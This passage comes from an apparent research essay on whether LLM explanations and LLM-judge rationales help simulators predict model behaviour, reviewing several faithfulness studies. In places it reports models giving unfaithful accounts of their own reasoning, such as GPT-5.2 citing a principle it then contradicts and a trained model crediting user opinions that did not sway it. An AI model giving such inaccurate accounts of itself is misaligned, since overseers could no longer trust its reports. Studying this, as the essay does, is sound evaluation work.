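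Unlike tests that edit what a rationale cites, this one does not require anyone to decide whether the rationale mentions a particular factor. Listing every factor does not improve a rationale's result, because the list does not help the simulator predict which score the model will give.

### Precision and generality

Earlier tests often asked people to predict a model's output on the same input that the explanation covered. An explanation could pass such a test by revealing the output, as a grant rationale would if it ended "hence a 7". *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by asking about related inputs. In its example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect the same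 answer about pork belly. GPT-4 instead answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

Their first measure, precision, is the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of new inputs for which the explanation supports a prediction, $h(x')$ is the simulator's prediction and $o(x')$ is the model's output. The second measure, generality, is the variety of inputs to which the explanation applies:

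$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two inputs in } C^*$$

A rationale can have high precision and low generality, or the reverse. "One supplier's quote is missing" may lead to correct predictions, but only for the few proposals with the same flaw. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality (at most 0.05). The generality score also depends heavily on the similarity measure. For one of their tasks, it was 0.93 when they compared sequences of words and 0.65 when they compared embeddings.

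### Measuring the error in points

Precision treats a prediction as right or wrong. If the judge's expected score is 7.1, a prediction of 7 is nearly right and a prediction of 4 is badly wrong, so an evaluator who is testing scores should use the average size of the error. The share of the error that the rationale removes is

$$G = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{without}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{with}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{without}}}$$

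where MAE is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. If the mean error falls from 1.2 points to 0.9, the rationale removes a quarter of it. A negative value means that the rationale made the predictions worse.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues apply the same formula to two-way decisions, replacing the mean error with the share of wrong predictions. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations reduced that share from 28.8% to 18.6%, a 36% reduction.

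No simulator can remove all of the error if the judge's scores vary from run to run. If perfect knowledge of the judge would still leave an error of 0.4 points, only 0.8 of the original 1.2 points can be removed, and the rationale has removed three-eighths of that. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by sampling many answers to each question. For Qwen 3 32B, a simulator that always knew the most likely answer would have removed 78% of the errors, and the explanations removed a little under half that many.

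*From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking a model for a rationale can change its answers, so the evaluator should also ask for one on the new items.

### Two further comparisons

A simulator without the rationale is not a sufficient baseline. Suppose the mean errors for the grant judge are as follows.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean error |
|---|---|
| One scored proposal | 1.2 |
| The scored proposal and its rationale | 0.9 |
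| The scored proposal and another proposal's rationale | 1.0 |
| A guess of 7 every time | 1.0 |

The constant guess does better than the simulator without a rationale. This can easily happen when a judge gives most proposals a 7, because a simulator that expects large differences between proposals will often be wrong. Compared with the constant guess, the rationale removes only a tenth of the error. (The best constant for this purpose is the median of the judge's scores on a separate set of proposals, since the median minimizes the mean absolute error.)

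The third row shows that a rationale written for a different proposal accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3-point improvement, so only 0.1 points depend on having the right rationale. Any rationale from this judge might reveal that the judge is lenient or cares about budgets, which could be true and useful but does not explain why this proposal got its score.

Without such a check, a simulator can do worse than random guessing. In a master's thesis, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) had a small model read a news article and pick out which of five summaries another model had written. It was right 6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, because it nearly always chose the most polished summary. Adding explanations that marked the influential sentences or phrases in the article raised accuracy to about 9% at best on the same articles, which was within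 the normal variation between runs and still below chance.

### Explaining a choice between two answers

The 2023 study included a task close to judging. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read a post and two responses, and had to choose the response that people would prefer and explain the choice. Chen and colleagues call this reward modelling because reward models make the same kind of comparison. Language models then wrote up to six new comparisons for each explanation, and GPT-4 used the explanation to predict which responses the model that wrote it would choose. In the second task, the models answered yes-or-no questions that required several facts, and people made the predictions instead of GPT-4.

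| Task | GPT-3.5, reasons first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, reasons first | GPT-4, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choice of response | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that the explanations had low precision. This describes the results on the yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would achieve 50%, better than the results on the choice of response. Writing the reasons first made no clear difference on either task.

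However, the high figures for the choice of response are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the simulator predicted without the explanation, so the explanations may have contributed little. In half of these tests, GPT-4 was also predicting its own choices, and it might have made the same choices again whatever the explanation was. It was also not always clear what an explanation implied. People's agreement on what to predict was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.27), and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.30).

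When Chen and colleagues made each model defend the answer it had rejected on the yes-or-no questions, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the measure can detect a false explanation.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02. Raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.38, so disagreement among raters cannot fully explain the near-zero correlation with precision. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

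### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about what a summary would include, since nobody can predict its exact wording. They split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". When a new article contained all of these points, they counted how many also appeared in the model's summary. They did the same for medical advice, where the explanation linked a patient's symptoms to recommended actions.

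With human annotators, the precision of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations was 0.81–0.89 for summaries and 0.51–0.59 for medical advice. The explanations were also more general for summaries (about 0.5) than for medical advice (0.20–0.26). Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a skill, such as summarizing, better than decisions that depend on specific knowledge.

The test worked less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries. In one case it listed possible heat-induced asthma as a symptom, when the explanation had proposed it as a cause. As a check, the researchers had the model write new outputs while following its original explanations, and precision rose to 1.00. This confirms that a model can get a perfect score if it follows its explanations. But such a model would probably also repeat a wrongly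 extracted point, so the check does not rule out splitting errors.

The study of summaries should also have tested explanations written for different articles. These might have done nearly as well, because the prompt told the model to keep its explanations abstract and almost any news summary will mention the key event. The same doubt applies to judges' rationales that praise clear aims and sound methods in general terms.

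### People and models as simulators

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth added the missing baseline by having simulators predict yes-or-no answers first without an explanation and then with one. When 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, made predictions about GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

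Judging by their comments, the volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. They struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not discussed, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 appeared to benefit much more, with average gains of about 31 and 15 percentage points. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. It attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

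The volunteers' accuracy also depended on the choice of new questions. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when a question differed only in a word such as "some" or "most", but 36% when it introduced an imaginary condition meant to reverse the answer. A judge's scores could likewise seem easy or hard to predict depending on which proposals the evaluator selects.

### The positive result

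Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most tasks, the models used a short record to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The new cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two details. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as simulators. They always saw the original case and the answer, with or without the explanation.

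Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 4–11 percentage points, and removed 11–37% of the errors. The share of errors removed ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. For some models, explanations of the moral dilemmas made predictions worse.

Part of the improvement came from the simulators predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same on the new case, the simulators wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. A rule that always predicted no change would avoid these errors without reading anything, so it would be a useful baseline alongside the constant guess.

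An explanation from a different model was nearly as useful as a model's own. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and the substitutes achieved 88–95% of the original gain. In all five families, models' own explanations still had an advantage of 2–4 percentage points in the share of errors removed. So they contained some information that the substitutes lacked, but most of their value came from information that another competent model could supply.

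The paper classes between 6% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had cited implied going straight again.

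The name "highly misleading" overstates some of these cases. An explanation can meet the definition even if the simulators would also have been wrong without it, so the definition includes cases that were simply hard to predict. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the new record differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sensitive details (race, sex or age).

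Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that when tests of this kind use familiar datasets, a simulator can do well by knowing the usual answer, without learning anything about the model it is simulating. Mayne and colleagues' baseline partly meets this objection, because simulators have the same knowledge with and without the explanation. But an explanation might still help by reminding the simulator which symptoms usually indicate heart disease, which would explain why another model's explanation works so well.

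### The negative result

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported no such benefit in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30.

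Each simulator read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits counted as effective if they moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if they moved it by 15 or less. The models being explained were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, and the five simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The simulators predicted no better with the two models' ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone.

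Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on explanations drawn from the editing experiments. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. They were specific and confident but often wrong, which may be explained by a separate test in which people described a dispute and said who they thought was at fault, and Qwen3-8B agreed with them. Training had taught the model to cite such opinions as influences, but not to tell when they had affected its verdict. It attributed its verdict to the person's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of those where it had made little or no difference.

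The paper's most prominent negative result is that three tools for reading a model's internal activations failed to help a simulator, but this does not bear on the explanations that models write.

### Why the two results differ

The studies described so far differ in what they asked simulators to predict and whether they measured the predictions without an explanation.

| Study | Prediction | Simulators | Baseline without explanation |
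|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes or no; the better of two responses | People; GPT-4 | No |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Points included in a text | People; GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| Hong and Roth | Yes or no | People; two models | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | One of two classes | Five models | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | Five models | Yes |

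The choice of explained model probably does not account for the conflict between the last two studies, because both tested Qwen3-8B's explanations. These removed 29% of the errors on the short records and none on the unexpected behaviours. However, Karvonen and colleagues had turned off the model's hidden reasoning.

Simulator strength explains at most part of the difference between the two studies. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest simulators gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11–12, because the strong ones already predicted well without them. An even stronger simulator, such as Opus 4.8, might gain even less. But in the later study, the untrained explanations did not help the weaker simulators either.

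The remaining possible cause of the difference is the tasks, which Karvonen and colleagues also suspect. A patient record has a short list of details, and an explanation can easily refer to the relevant ones. Conversations are long, and the researchers had selected behaviour because it was surprising. Even the edits that had no effect were based on hypotheses that an investigator had considered worth testing, so an explanation helped only if it identified the real cause among several plausible ones. A correct explanation might still not have addressed the particular edit.

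Judging resembles both tasks. The judge reads a long text, as in the conversations, but it gives a single score and usually applies familiar criteria. Rationales may therefore be more useful for ordinary scores than for surprising ones, though an auditor is likely to be most interested in the surprising ones.

The two groups also reached different conclusions about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of small models on identical data about one of them, and the model predicting its own behaviour did no better than the other. Their test involved predicting the effects of edits after training, not writing explanations, so it does not directly contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found. Mayne and colleagues accept that this advantage may come from facts models learned about themselves during training rather than from introspection.

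### A test with held-out scores

None of the five studies had a simulator predict a number. In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, described earlier, small models recovered scores from rationales, but each rationale was about the essay being scored, so it could reveal the score.

An evaluator could test rationales by turning them into a rubric. A judge model scores 100 grant proposals and explains each score. A second model reads 50 of the proposals with their scores and rationales, then writes a rubric meant to reproduce the judge's scores. A third model applies the rubric to the other 50 proposals, and the evaluator compares its scores with the judge's.

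The important comparison is with a rubric written from the same 50 proposals and scores but without the rationales, because past scores alone can reveal a good deal about a judge, as fitted weights do. Suppose the mean error is 1.1 points with the original marking instructions, 0.8 with a rubric based on the scores, and 0.7 with a rubric based on the scores and rationales. Adding the rationales would then reduce the error by only 0.1 points, although a comparison with the original instructions alone would suggest a reduction of 0.4.

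The third model may give lower scores than the judge even when the rubric is correct. The evaluator can allow for this by subtracting the average gap on the first 50 proposals, or by also comparing how the two models rank the proposals. A copy of the judge would be a poor choice for the third model, because it would share the judge's scoring tendencies and might predict the scores well with any rubric.

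A rubric combines many rationales, so its success at predicting new scores would support their overall account of how the judge scores, but it wouldn't confirm any single rationale. To test a single rationale, the evaluator would need to return to the original design, with one scored proposal and a set of new ones.

### Prediction and faithfulness

A false rationale can still lead to good predictions. Suppose the grant judge favours famous universities, but its rationales credit detailed methods. If proposals from famous universities usually have more detailed methods, a simulator that relies on the rationale will predict the scores well. The error will show only on proposals that break this pattern, such as one with detailed methods from a little-known university. Mayne and colleagues prefer real records to artificial edits because real records are more natural, and they limit this problem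 by allowing only two details to change. Real grant proposals would differ in many ways at once, so the link between famous universities and detailed methods could remain in the test set.

A true rationale can also fail to help predict new scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The explanation may be accurate but not help a simulator predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model believes about dollar bills. Similarly, "the budget is thin" may be the real reason for one score but give little help in predicting the scores of ten new proposals with sound budgets.

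An explanation can help predict a system's behavior even if the system did not write it. Kim and colleagues had a language model explain the decisions of separate programs that played a survival game. At first the explanations scored 0.98 or more for relevance and fluency, but only 14–18% of the predictions drawn from them were correct. The researchers then tested the explanations' claims by changing the state of the game and observing what the program did. After the language model removed or rewrote the claims that failed, 46% of the predictions were correct. An evaluator could similarly improve a judge's rationales by editing proposals, having the judge score them again, and deleting claims that the new scores contradicted. The revised rationales would predict the judge's scores better, but the improvement would come from the experiments rather than the judge's account of itself.

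Hong and Roth similarly say that their results do not establish that explanations are faithful, because an explanation can help people predict a model without describing how it decides. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, discussed earlier, support this, since a measure of this kind could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

Items are most informative when two sensible rationales lead to different predictions. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models then gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five simulators predicted a model's new answer correctly when given that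 model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.
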